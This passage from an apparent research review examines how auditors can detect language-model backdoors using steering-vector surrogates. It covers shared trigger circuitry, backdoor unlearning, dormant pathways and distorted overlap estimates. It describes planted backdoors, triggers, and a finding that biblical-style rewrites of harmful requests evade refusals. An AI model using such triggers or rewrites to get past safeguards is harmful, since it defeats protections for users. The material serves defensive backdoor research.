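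The vectors at the last two layers differ most clearly. The last-layer vector mainly makes the model start its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The vector one layer earlier improved accuracy more, mostly by acting through the MLP, and it also favored words about calculation and symbols that begin comments in code. As in the refusal experiments, attention scores hardly mattered. Similarly, a vector that makes a model answer "Quito" might only raise that word's score at the last layer, but at an earlier layer it might change how the model treats the user's suggestion.

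The trigger's signal also changes from layer to layer. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin et al., 2026) studied models that process images as patches, much as language models process tokens. In each model, a single direction in the residual stream controlled the backdoor. When the trigger was the same pattern in every image, adding a separate vector at each position worked best in the earliest layers, where the model had not yet combined information from different patches. When the trigger varied from image to image, fixed vectors in early layers worked less well than the trigger itself.

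A vector that stands in for a text trigger may have the same problem if the auditor adds it at too early a layer. In the Gaperon models, Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger's representation forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. Before it forms, the vector has no single state to reproduce.

### Comparing triggers with each other

If different triggers for a behavior all work through one mechanism, a surrogate may have only that mechanism to find. Iwahana and colleagues tested this by planting pairs of backdoors in the same model, all of which made it comply with harmful requests. The triggers were inserted words or random strings, rewrites in a biblical or Shakespearean style, and rewrites with one of two sentence structures. The researchers measured the average change in last-token activations that each trigger caused over 50 prompts, then computed the cosine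 similarity between the two changes in each pair.

From the middle layers on, the cosine was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and mostly 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. In early layers, it varied with the type. This pattern is consistent with the model recognizing each type of trigger separately and then using the results in the same way. However, the model learned both backdoors in the same training run, with the same goal, which may have made shared circuitry more likely. The outputs were also similar, which can raise the cosine by itself.

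Some of the similarity between the two style triggers may come from the old-fashioned English itself rather than from the backdoors. Iwahana and colleagues also tested biblical rewrites on Llama models that had a random-string or sentence-structure backdoor and had never trained on such rewrites. The rewrites avoided a refusal 83% to 86% of the time, compared with 3% to 5% without any trigger. So rewriting a harmful request in this style seems to get past the model's refusals even without a backdoor for that style, or at least past the keyword check that the researchers used to detect refusals.

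In a small comparison more directly relevant to stand-ins, the same researchers tested two planted triggers against a suffix they had found by searching for text that makes the model comply with a harmful request. They selected 16 prompts on which all three produced responses with nearly the same meaning. The activation changes from the two triggers were more similar to each other than either was to the change from the suffix, especially in the middle and later layers. The suffix is a stand-in, but it alters the input instead of the activations. It probably works by overcoming refusal and may not involve the backdoor at all. With only 16 prompts, the result is tentative, but it suggests that a stand-in can produce the same response as a trigger while changing the activations differently.

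In the 8B Gaperon model, the French and German triggers share at least five of their ten most important heads. *LLM Forensics* also looked for sparse-autoencoder features that detect both triggers. In the 8B model, it found some in 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible, with an average Jaccard index of 0.37. It found none in the 1B model's 10 eligible layers. The amount of sharing between triggers can therefore depend on model size, even within one family and with similar behaviors.

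### Removing one backdoor by training against another

Iwahana and colleagues tested for shared circuitry more directly by planting a known backdoor, triggered by the word "BadMagic", in a model that already had an unknown one. They then trained the model to refuse harmful requests containing this word and measured how often the unknown backdoor still worked. In the three Llama models on which they had also tested BEEAR, the unknown backdoor's success rate fell from at least 78% to 1% when its trigger was a random string, 7% when it was Shakespearean style, and 2% when it was a sentence structure. The models remained about as helpful as before. Planting the known backdoor had not weakened the unknown ones, so the drop came from the refusal training.

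The style result is especially interesting because refusal fine-tuning and BEEAR both left that trigger working on more than half of the prompts. A second trigger may share more circuitry with the unknown trigger than BEEAR's perturbation does, but this is only a hint because the methods also differ in other ways, including how they train the model.

Removing the known backdoor could disable an unknown one by changing either how the model recognizes triggers or what happens after it recognizes one. In a model with only the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" already worked 33% of the time, compared with 5% for no trigger, although the model had never seen the word as a trigger. The model had evidently learned a loose rule about odd strings, and training it to ignore one may have taught it to ignore others. This doesn't explain the results for the style and sentence-structure backdoors. In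 those models, "BadMagic" initially worked only 9% and 5% of the time, but training against it still disabled both backdoors. Either the triggers share circuitry that acts after recognition, or the training made refusal stronger in general.

To see whether the method depends on refusal, the researchers repeated the experiment with backdoors that make the model begin its reply to a harmless request with an insult. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, removing the known backdoor reduced the success of the unknown ones from at least 96% to at most 3%. Stronger refusal can't explain this drop, but the known and unknown backdoors used the same insult, so the model may have just learned to avoid that phrase. Its helpfulness score also fell from about 4.6 to 4.0.

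The method mostly failed when the two backdoors had different tasks. Removing a known backdoor for the insult barely affected an unknown one for harmful compliance. The triggers were "BadMagic" and a random string, which a model might recognize in similar ways, so the removal should have transferred if it worked mainly by disabling recognition. The failure suggests that the shared part lies closer to the behavior. However, the tasks also used different prompts, harmless for the insult and harmful for compliance, so the training may just not have generalized from one to the other.

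Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found more transfer between tasks. They studied six models, each with up to eight backdoors. Two backdoors switch the output to French or German, two make its tone positive or negative, two put the text in uppercase or lowercase, and two produce a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They removed one backdoor at a time by training on text in which its trigger had no effect. As a control, they also trained on text without triggers, and the backdoors remained intact.

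In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor left French almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors were also the hardest to remove by targeting other kinds, and mostly remained. In Gaperon-8B, whose language triggers date from its original training, removing either language backdoor removed the other.

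All the triggers in these experiments are three unusual words in a row, so the models could have learned to ignore phrases of that kind, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. But if the models had learned only that, the fixed-sentence backdoors should have disappeared along with the others, and they didn't. Some of the transfer probably depends on the behavior, although the models may simply have learned the fixed sentences more deeply.

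To investigate why removal transfers, the researchers measured how much each attention head and MLP changes when a backdoor is removed. Let dᵢ(ℓ) be the average change in component ℓ, on prompts with a particular trigger, after removing backdoor i. The distance between two removals is

D(i, j) = Σₗ |dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ)|.

A small distance means the two removals change each component by similar amounts. As training against one backdoor continued, a second backdoor usually kept working until this distance fell below a threshold, and then the second backdoor's success rate dropped sharply. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining success rate averaged 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and was 0.72 in Gaperon-8B.

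These correlations show that successful transfers change the same components by similar amounts, but the changes may still differ because the measure doesn't account for direction. Two removals could push a head's output in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero. The measure also describes how training changes the model, which is only indirectly related to how the model computed the behavior before that training.

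### Where the routes probably meet

The evidence for shared circuitry is strongest in the late layers. In Gaperon-8B, three of the heads that matter most for both the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, close to the final MLP that both signals share. Lasnier and colleagues also compared the average output of the most strongly shared head in triggered and ordinary contexts. Cosine similarities ranged from 0.13 to 0.80 across the models when the language was the same, and were closer to zero when the languages differed.

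When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text both with and without the trigger. But disabling the heads had no significant effect on predicting French text in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in Gaperon's training, which may have made French a default for these models. A head can therefore rank highly in both lists without the model depending on it.

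The effects of different perturbations also converge toward the end of the network. Sinii and colleagues compared the average changes that their vectors caused in the final activations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The changes caused by vectors from any two layers before the last had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, despite differing earlier in the network. The change caused by the last-layer vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the others.

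Perturbed and triggered runs that produce French must overlap somewhat, because both have to end by raising the scores of French words. This overlap may reveal little about what caused the switch to French. In the autoencoder results from layer 31, after the final MLP, the feature that best detected the French trigger mostly promoted common French words. Adding such features to clean prompts produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing them didn't reduce triggered French at all, so they reflected a switch to French that had already been determined.

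An auditor can therefore reasonably expect a successful surrogate and the real trigger to share some of the late circuitry that carries out the behavior. If "Quartz ledger:" has a separate mechanism, it probably lies earlier, after the model recognizes the phrase and before it raises Quito above Lima. No one seems to have compared triggered and perturbed runs in that part of the network.

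## When does a perturbation give the right behavior through the wrong mechanism?

A vector that makes the capital-city model answer Quito might work through components that normally do nothing, rather than through the circuit that "Quartz ledger:" activates or the model's ordinary tendency to agree with its user. The auditor would then map a mechanism that plays no part in either behavior.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call an activation divergent if it lies outside the region that natural inputs produce. The divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, because the model then reaches its answer through a computation it doesn't otherwise perform.

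### Leaving the natural region

Even mild interventions produce divergence. Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around a center c. A researcher takes one activation at c + (r, 0) and another at c + (0, r), both on the edge of the disc, and combines the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other. The result is c + (r, r), and its distance from the center is

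√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r.

The patched activation is therefore outside the disc, although each of its coordinates comes from a natural activation. Grant and colleagues extended the proof to higher dimensions, where the only convex regions that avoid the problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested three common interventions in language models, including adding a mean-difference vector and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and found that all three moved activations away from the natural distribution.

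To define harmless divergence, let ψ be the computation from the chosen layer to the output and X the set of natural activations at that layer. The behavioral null-space is

N(ψ, X) = { v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X }.

Adding a vector from this set never changes the output. For example, if the rest of the model depends only on h₁ − h₂, adding the same amount to h₁ and h₂ has no effect on the output.

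A working surrogate changes the answer, so it can't lie entirely in the null-space, but a large part of it might. Whether that part is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A vector can leave the output unchanged and still alter the layers in between, which would matter to someone comparing circuits. No amount of divergence refutes the claim that a vector is sufficient to produce Quito, but enough of it would refute the claim that the vector works through the trigger's mechanism.

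### A vector that activates a silent unit

Grant and colleagues give a small example of the pernicious case. An activation with four numbers feeds into three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the sum of the units is positive and B if it is zero. Each class has two natural activations. A steering vector is usually computed as the difference between the class averages, which here is d = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

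| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) + d | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) + d | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The vector changes both B answers to A. For the first B activation, it works entirely through the hidden unit u₃, which is inactive on all four natural activations. For the other, it works through u₁, which also produces the answer for one of the natural A activations. Grant and colleagues attribute the vector's success to u₃, but the last row shows that this explains only the first case. A single vector can therefore use a hidden pathway on one prompt and a normal component on another, so a researcher who checks one prompt can't assume that the rest work the same way.

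A hidden pathway can also have consequences that don't appear at first. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, whose score is u₃ plus a signal from the context, minus 1. On the first B activation, the vector sets u₃ to 0.5. If the context signal is 0.8, C scores 0.3 and A scores 0.25, so the network answers C. Without the vector, C would score −0.2 and lose. A surrogate might produce Quito on every prompt the auditor tries but do something else in another context. Grant and colleagues point out that ruling this out would require testing every possible context.

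The components of a hidden pathway can also be active on natural inputs. For example, a network might compute h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2, where h₁ and h₂ are equal on every natural input and so always cancel. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives an output of 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ from the second activation into the first produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which gives −1. The sign changes as expected, but on natural inputs the output depends only on h₃ and h₄. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in real models.

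### The dispute over dormant routes

Researchers already disagreed about whether such a false success was possible. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, starts from an even simpler network. The network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output does not depend on h₁. h₂ is dormant, meaning that it never varies but would affect the output if it did. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

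Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the ignored number, h₁, with the dormant one, h₂. The hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h₃. The two inputs differ in h₁, and the patch turns part of that difference into a change in h₂, which affects the output.

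MLPs have many directions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the hidden space, have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues tested the model on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which it should complete with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by gradient descent. Patching along this direction from one prompt into another is meant to make the model behave as if the names had switched places.

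| What they patched at layer 8 | Reduction in the model's preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the main name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% |

The MLP direction gets most of its effect from a part that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP doesn't help. This suggests the MLP doesn't normally carry information about the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

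They consider the residual stream safer, because every update to a token position passes through it and no earlier component can bypass the patch. That is only partly reassuring for surrogates, because an auditor who adds a steering vector can choose any length and push directly along a dormant direction. A patch can move an activation only as far as two real runs differ along the chosen direction, so the ignored part of that direction has to supply the difference.

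Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these cases illusions. They regard them as facts about geometry, since there is no reason for natural activations to vary only in directions that the next layer uses. They also show that the test would classify h₃ in the three-number network as an illusion, although everyone agrees that this direction is real. Removing the part of h₃'s direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

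The same calculation leaves 40% for the combined direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory, so the real carrier does worse on this test. Rescaling what remains to length 1 doesn't help, because both directions then keep their full effect. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this network, where rotating the hidden numbers would swap the roles. They argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

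Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction reduced GPT-2's preference by 46.7% but changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right without intervention. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components usually contribute to a signal, and that three contributions of this size would be enough to change the answer.

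The second experiment changed factual answers, for example by making GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The directions worked, but failed once the ignored part was removed. Wu and colleagues reply that each direction came from a single pair of facts and was never tested on others, so it probably just makes the model return one particular answer.

This seems right as criticism of a method for locating facts. But an auditor who optimizes a separate perturbation for each prompt until the model says "Quito" is following almost the same procedure. So the experiment that Wu and colleagues reject as a way to study normal computation illustrates fairly well how a targeted surrogate might go wrong. Neither side had a real model in which the right and wrong routes were both known.

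### Planting the wrong route

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a September 2026 preprint, Liu and Chen created that situation by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In their gender task, the model continues a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In their agreement task, it continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is".

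Each pathway consists of units that compute

a(x) = max(0, u · z(x) − b).

Here z(x) is the input to a later MLP at the last token, and u is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations above the largest value of u · z(x) on any benchmark prompt, so every unit is inactive on all the prompts and the model's answers don't change. An intervention in an earlier layer can still push u · z(x) above b. If it exceeds b by one standard deviation, a typical unit changes the difference between the two answers' scores by about 3.

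Each configuration had 24 units. Half responded to directions in which activations normally vary a lot, so an intervention can activate them by going too far in a natural direction. The other half responded to directions in which activations hardly vary.

Liu and Chen varied where the units sent their output. In some models the units were new neurons that acted directly on the model's output, and in others they drove either one or 64 existing neurons. These pathways were visible, meaning that individual neurons left their normal range. In a harder version, the units drove 128 neurons, but Liu and Chen clipped each neuron to its normal range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

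Liu and Chen could label every intervention exactly by running it with the pathways on and then off. Suppose the intended answer leads by 4 with the pathways on and by 1 with them off. The pathways then supply three quarters of the lead, which is more than half, so Liu and Chen call the intervention pathway-dominated. The model would still give the intended answer without the pathways, though. If the lead were −1 with them off, the answer would change, and Liu and Chen would also count the intervention as a wrong-mechanism success.

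The main experiment used distributed alignment search on the residual stream with the pathways present. The table shows the share of successes that were pathway-dominated, and gives a range where it combines the three visible versions.

| Model | Gender, visible pathways | Gender, in-range pathways | Agreement, visible pathways | Agreement, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 17% | 0.2–7% | 7% |
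| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

On the gender task, gradient descent almost always used a visible pathway when there was one, even though the models have their own way of choosing a pronoun. On the agreement task, it used the in-range pathways much less often in most cases in the smaller models. Liu and Chen attribute this to the strength of the natural signal for agreement, which would make the search less likely to use another pathway.

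A direction can activate the pathways without being optimized against them. Liu and Chen also found directions in the unmodified models and applied them, at 0.2 to 4 times the normal strength, to models with pathways. Across the four models, the visible pathways dominated 31% to 77% of the successes on gender. The search could not have fitted these directions to pathways that didn't exist yet, so moving too far along an ordinary direction must often be enough to activate them. Auditors run the same risk when they lengthen a steering vector until they see an effect.

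In another variation, Liu and Chen excluded from the search the parts of the activations where the natural signal should be, namely the 32 directions of greatest variation and the direction found in the unmodified model. With visible pathways present, the search still succeeded on 8% to 26% of gender examples, and 76% to 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated.

This is a reason for caution about searches for many orthogonal vectors, such as Mack and Turner's. Once the search has found all the natural directions for a behavior, later vectors may be more likely to produce it unnaturally. But their search isn't optimized for a chosen answer, so the comparison is only approximate.

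Liu and Chen's pathways were also easy to find, because the thresholds sat just above the natural range and the outputs were strong. The experiment shows what optimization does when such a pathway is available, but it doesn't measure how many exist in ordinary models.

### How often it happens in unmodified models

To estimate that, Liu and Chen repeated the interventions on the original models. Those models had no planted pathway to turn off, so Liu and Chen restricted later neurons to the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer. They counted a success as relying on abnormal activity if the restriction removed more than a typical natural lead.

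Standard interventions almost never gave the right behavior through the wrong mechanism. Swapping whole activations, adding mean-difference vectors and patching along directions from distributed alignment search each did so at most 0.8% of the time, in every model and task. This supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about how much dormant routes matter in practice.

Restricted searches gave the same result in most of the models. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded the direction of greatest variation and the direction found by the unrestricted search. The restricted search still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes relied on abnormal activity. The natural signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

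Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When the one or four directions of greatest variation were excluded, about 30% of the successes on agreement relied on abnormal activity (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as did 12% to 14% of those on gender. When 32 were excluded, only 2 of 55 successes on agreement did. The cases with one or four exclusions all came from interventions at the last token in layer 20, and involved neurons that natural inputs also activate, but less strongly. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may compensate when neurons are restricted.

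The method also misses some kinds of pathway almost entirely. When Liu and Chen applied it to the models with planted pathways, it detected 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways, but no more than 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. It covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would also miss a pathway through attention. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence against visible pathways through those neurons, but very little evidence about other hidden pathways.

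The low rates offer limited reassurance about surrogates, because most of the standard interventions copy or average activations from real prompts that show the other answer, and an auditor without the trigger doesn't have those prompts. Overshooting and restricted searches come closest to an auditor's search, and the wrong mechanism was more common in them.

### A backdoor's circuit is dormant too

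None of these experiments involved a backdoor, so applying their results to hidden behaviors is an inference. If the natural inputs are taken to be clean inputs, a backdoor's own circuit counts as a hidden pathway, because no clean input activates it but a successful surrogate can.

Liu and Chen's planted units resemble small backdoors. Each has no effect on ordinary prompts but pushes the model toward a particular output once the activations pass a threshold. Some may have real triggers, because Liu and Chen set the thresholds using short template sentences, and other text could easily exceed them. In that case, the "wrong mechanism" would be a circuit whose trigger wasn't in the benchmark.

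There is some direct evidence that backdoors use dormant components, but it comes from other kinds of networks. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes a face-recognition network in which some neurons respond to backdoored pictures but are otherwise dormant. Removing the neurons that were least active on clean pictures greatly reduced the backdoor's success with little loss of accuracy.

But the same approach fails on other backdoors. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019), removing neurons this way didn't affect the backdoor at all. If the backdoor and normal traffic had used separate neurons, the correlation between each neuron's activity and the presence of the trigger would have been 1 or 0. Many values fell in between, which suggests that most neurons were involved in both.

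*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar failure in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Removing the neurons that fired least on clean data never reduced the poisoning attack's success rate by more than 0.28, and the largest reductions varied so much between runs that they may be noise. The attack changes training inputs but leaves their labels correct, and the proposed explanation is that the network therefore has to learn the trigger with neurons it already uses for clean data.

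A backdoor in a language model probably uses some mechanisms of its own and some that it shares with ordinary behavior. In Gaperon-8B, for instance, the Latin trigger's signal seems to have its own route through the middle layers but shares the final MLP with ordinary French. The phrase "silent on clean inputs" may therefore describe a particular pattern of activity better than any set of neurons.

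Optimization tends to exploit dormant circuits, meaning ones that no benchmark prompt activates. This is a defect for a researcher studying how a model chooses between "he" and "she", but it should help an auditor to the extent that a backdoor is dormant, because the auditor is looking for such circuits. A penalty that keeps later activations close to clean ones could steer the search away from them.

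How much this helps depends on the backdoor. Liu and Chen's thresholds were at most 0.8 standard deviations beyond the benchmark prompts. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" might move the activations so much further that a search starting from clean prompts would have no gradient to follow. A backdoor spread over neurons that stay in their normal ranges might also be harder to find. On gender, only 6% to 25% of the search's successes used such pathways.

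The same property makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose an auditor finds that a vector produces Quito through units that never respond to clean questions. These units could be the backdoor's circuit or an artifact, meaning a pathway that only a perturbation can activate.

| Route to Quito | Active on clean inputs | Active under the surrogate | Active when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|---|
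| Ordinary agreement | yes, when the model agrees with a user | yes, if the surrogate uses it | possibly |
| Backdoor circuit | no | yes, if the surrogate uses it | yes |
| Artifact | no | yes, if the surrogate uses it | no |

Only the last column distinguishes the backdoor from an artifact, and an auditor can't fill it in without the trigger. Discarding every vector that works through silent units would remove the ones that activate the backdoor, but keeping them all would let artifacts into the overlap estimate, where they would be mistaken for part of the hidden behavior's mechanism.

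Finding units that are inactive on clean inputs is still weak evidence of a backdoor. Visible abnormal activity was rare in the unmodified models, at least under standard interventions, so an auditor who finds many vectors that produce the same odd behavior through the same inactive units has some reason to suspect that training put those units there. But about 30% of the successes in some searches on Qwen2.5-7B looked abnormal even though the model had no planted backdoor, which weakens this inference.

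## How do such artifacts distort estimates of overlap?

An auditor who measures overlap with a surrogate can get a figure that is too high or too low, and hidden pathways are only one reason. An invented example shows how several of these errors arise and can cancel each other out.

Suppose the capital-city model's ordinary tendency to agree with users runs on a circuit of 100 edges, 40 before the injection layer and 60 after it. The circuit for "Quartz ledger:" also has 40 edges before the injection layer and 60 after. The two circuits have 10 early edges and 30 late ones in common. Dividing the shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit gives the true overlap:

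overlap(triggered, ordinary) = (10 + 30) / 100 = 0.40

### The missing early edges

A surrogate changes nothing before the injection layer, so edges before that layer cannot carry its effect. Suppose an auditor considers only edges from that layer on, as Cheng and colleagues do, and has a surrogate that exactly reproduces that part of the trigger's circuit. If the surrogate's circuit has 60 edges, 30 of which are also in the ordinary circuit, the estimated overlap is 30/60 = 0.50.

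This estimate is too high because it leaves out the part of the trigger's circuit that overlaps least with ordinary agreement. It would be too low if the early edges overlapped more than the late ones. If 30 of the 40 early edges were shared, the true overlap would be 0.60, but the surrogate would still give 0.50. For a trigger like "Quartz ledger:", an overestimate seems more likely, because a model doesn't need to recognize that phrase to agree with a user.

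The direction of the error also depends on the measure. The true Jaccard index in this example is 40/160 = 0.25. If the auditor compares the surrogate's circuit with the whole ordinary circuit, the index is 30/130 = 0.23, which is slightly too low because the ordinary circuit's early edges stay in the denominator. If the auditor cuts both circuits at the injection layer, the index is 30/90 = 0.33, which is too high.

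In Gaperon-8B, a surrogate added at layer 8 would completely miss the stage where the trigger's representation forms. In the 1B model, however, Lasnier and colleagues found that the German trigger's representation first forms at an intermediate token and reaches the trigger's last token only around layer 12, so a surrogate added at layer 8 would miss only part of the process.

Knowing the trigger doesn't fully solve this problem. Most of the heads that stood out for the triggers in the 8B model were in the upper third of the network, long after the trigger's representation had formed. The early processing is spread over many heads, which probably explains why so few of them rank in the top ten. The Jaccard values that Lasnier and colleagues reported for the real triggers therefore also mainly measure overlap among late heads.

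### Artifact edges

Suppose 15 of the surrogate's 60 edges are artifacts, which the trigger never uses, and 25 of the other 45 are also in the ordinary circuit. The estimated overlap is 25/60 = 0.42 if the ordinary circuit contains none of the artifact edges, and 40/60 = 0.67 if it contains all of them.

| Circuit compared with the ordinary one | Edges | Also in the ordinary circuit | Overlap | Also in the trigger's circuit |
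|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, whole network | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 100 |
| Trigger, after the injection layer | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 60 |
| Surrogate without artifacts | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 60 |
| Surrogate, no artifact in the ordinary circuit | 60 | 25 | 0.42 | 45 |
| Surrogate, every artifact in the ordinary circuit | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 45 |

In both of the last two rows, the surrogate's circuit shares 45 of 60 edges with the trigger's, but the overlap estimates differ by 0.25. So even an auditor who knew how closely a surrogate matched the trigger wouldn't know whether the overlap estimate was too high or too low.

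The estimate of 0.42 is close to the true whole-network overlap of 0.40 only because two errors nearly cancel. Leaving out the early edges raises the figure from 0.40 to 0.50, and the artifacts lower it to 0.42. As an estimate of overlap after the injection layer, 0.42 is 0.08 too low. A better surrogate, without artifacts, would give an estimate further from the whole-network value.

Which case is more likely depends on the kind of artifact. The ordinary circuit can't contain new neurons, such as some of those Liu and Chen planted, but it may well contain an existing neuron that an artifact drives. However, if training had put the new neurons inside an MLP that ordinary agreement also uses, a researcher who treated whole MLPs as single units could count the edge into that MLP as shared. Coarse units can therefore push the estimate toward the 0.67 case.

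### Where attention heads look

Refusal vectors mostly change what attention heads pass on and have little effect on which tokens the heads attend to. Cheng and colleagues examined the most important edges in their circuits, taking the top 100 in Gemma 2 2B and the top 1,000 and 1,500 in two larger models. Almost none led into the queries and keys, which determine what a head attends to. Most led into attention values, MLPs or the output layer.

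The trigger's circuit, by contrast, may include late edges into queries and keys. To answer "Quito", for example, the model probably has to copy the word from the user's suggestion, and the trigger might work by making a late head attend to it. If ordinary agreement depends on the same change in attention, a surrogate that works only through values will lack some of the shared edges, and the overlap estimate will be too low. If these edges serve only the trigger, leaving them out will make the estimate too high.

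Refusal may also be a poor guide to this backdoor. Cheng and colleagues show that the prompt changes only the scale of a vector's direct contribution to a head's output. Removing this contribution caused 73% as much damage as freezing the attention values altogether. A vector that works this way can push a model toward refusal on any prompt, but it can't make the model name Quito for one country and a different wrong city for the next. To reproduce the backdoor across questions, a fixed vector would have to change how the model treats the user's suggestion, which might involve attention scores more than refusal does.

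### A component present in every perturbed run

Comparing directions brings a different problem. Cheng and colleagues add the same vector at every token position. The vector stays in the residual stream, so at a later layer the change on prompt i is

perturbed − clean = d + rᵢ

where d is the vector and rᵢ is the model's response, meaning the total change in what the later components write.

Suppose d and the responses to two prompts have the same length and are at right angles to one another. The cosine between the two total changes is then 0.5 because both include d, even though the cosine between the responses is 0. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the surrogate works in much the same way on both prompts.

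When the auditor compares the surrogate with ordinary behavior, d can make the cosine too high or too low. If d points along the ordinary direction, it raises the cosine regardless of how the model responds. If the response points exactly along the ordinary direction but d is perpendicular to it, the cosine falls from 1 to 0.71, assuming d and the response have the same length.

Ordinary activations also have a common component. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) clustered activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160m and compared the clusters' centers. Subtracting the overall mean reduced the average cosine between centers from 0.362 to 0.002. As *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out, a constant offset like this cancels in a difference of two means, so it doesn't affect the cosines that an overlap estimate uses. The surrogate's d doesn't cancel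 because the clean run doesn't contain it.

The auditor knows d exactly and can subtract it from the measured change after the run, without affecting the behavior. It is riskier to estimate a common direction from several vectors and remove it from them before steering. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) tried this with vectors for four emotions in a speech model. One direction accounted for 61% to 64% of the vectors' combined squared length. Removing it changed the cosine between the angry and happy vectors from 0.69 to −0.56 at one layer. The altered angry vector produced less anger than no steering at all, so the common direction had evidently helped the vector produce anger.

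### The same answer by any route

Any two runs that answer Quito have to raise the score of that word, so their late activations will be similar whatever mechanism produced the answer. Shared inputs cause a similar problem in early layers. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) found that two networks can seem to represent data alike just because some of the inputs resemble each other, and proposes regressing out that resemblance. Subtracting the clean run's activations removes much of the input's effect but can't remove the output's, because the answer is part of what changed.

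Iwahana and colleagues tested how much similar outputs explain the high cosines between the activation changes caused by their planted triggers. They gave a Llama model 99 harmful requests, once with "BadMagic" and once with a random-string trigger, and compared the meanings of the two responses using sentence embeddings. Only four pairs of responses had a similarity below 0.65. In one pair, the model answered a request for a spam script with a prose description under one trigger and code under the other. On these four prompts, the activation changes still had high cosines in the middle and later layers.

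The researchers treat this as supporting evidence because they used only four prompts. The comparison itself also has a problem. In the spam example, the model complies under both triggers, and compliance may be the part of the output that matters for a backdoor that overcomes refusal. The activations also come from the last input token, so they may reflect how a response begins more than what it says later.

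Their comparison of the triggers with a suffix found by search is more informative. The triggers' activation changes were closer to each other than to the suffix's even though the outputs matched, so similar outputs can't explain all of the resemblance between the triggers, though they could still explain much of it. The cosine between the suffix and a trigger is a rough upper limit on the output's contribution, because the two runs may also share some mechanism. An auditor would learn more by comparing a surrogate's cosine with a baseline like this than with zero.

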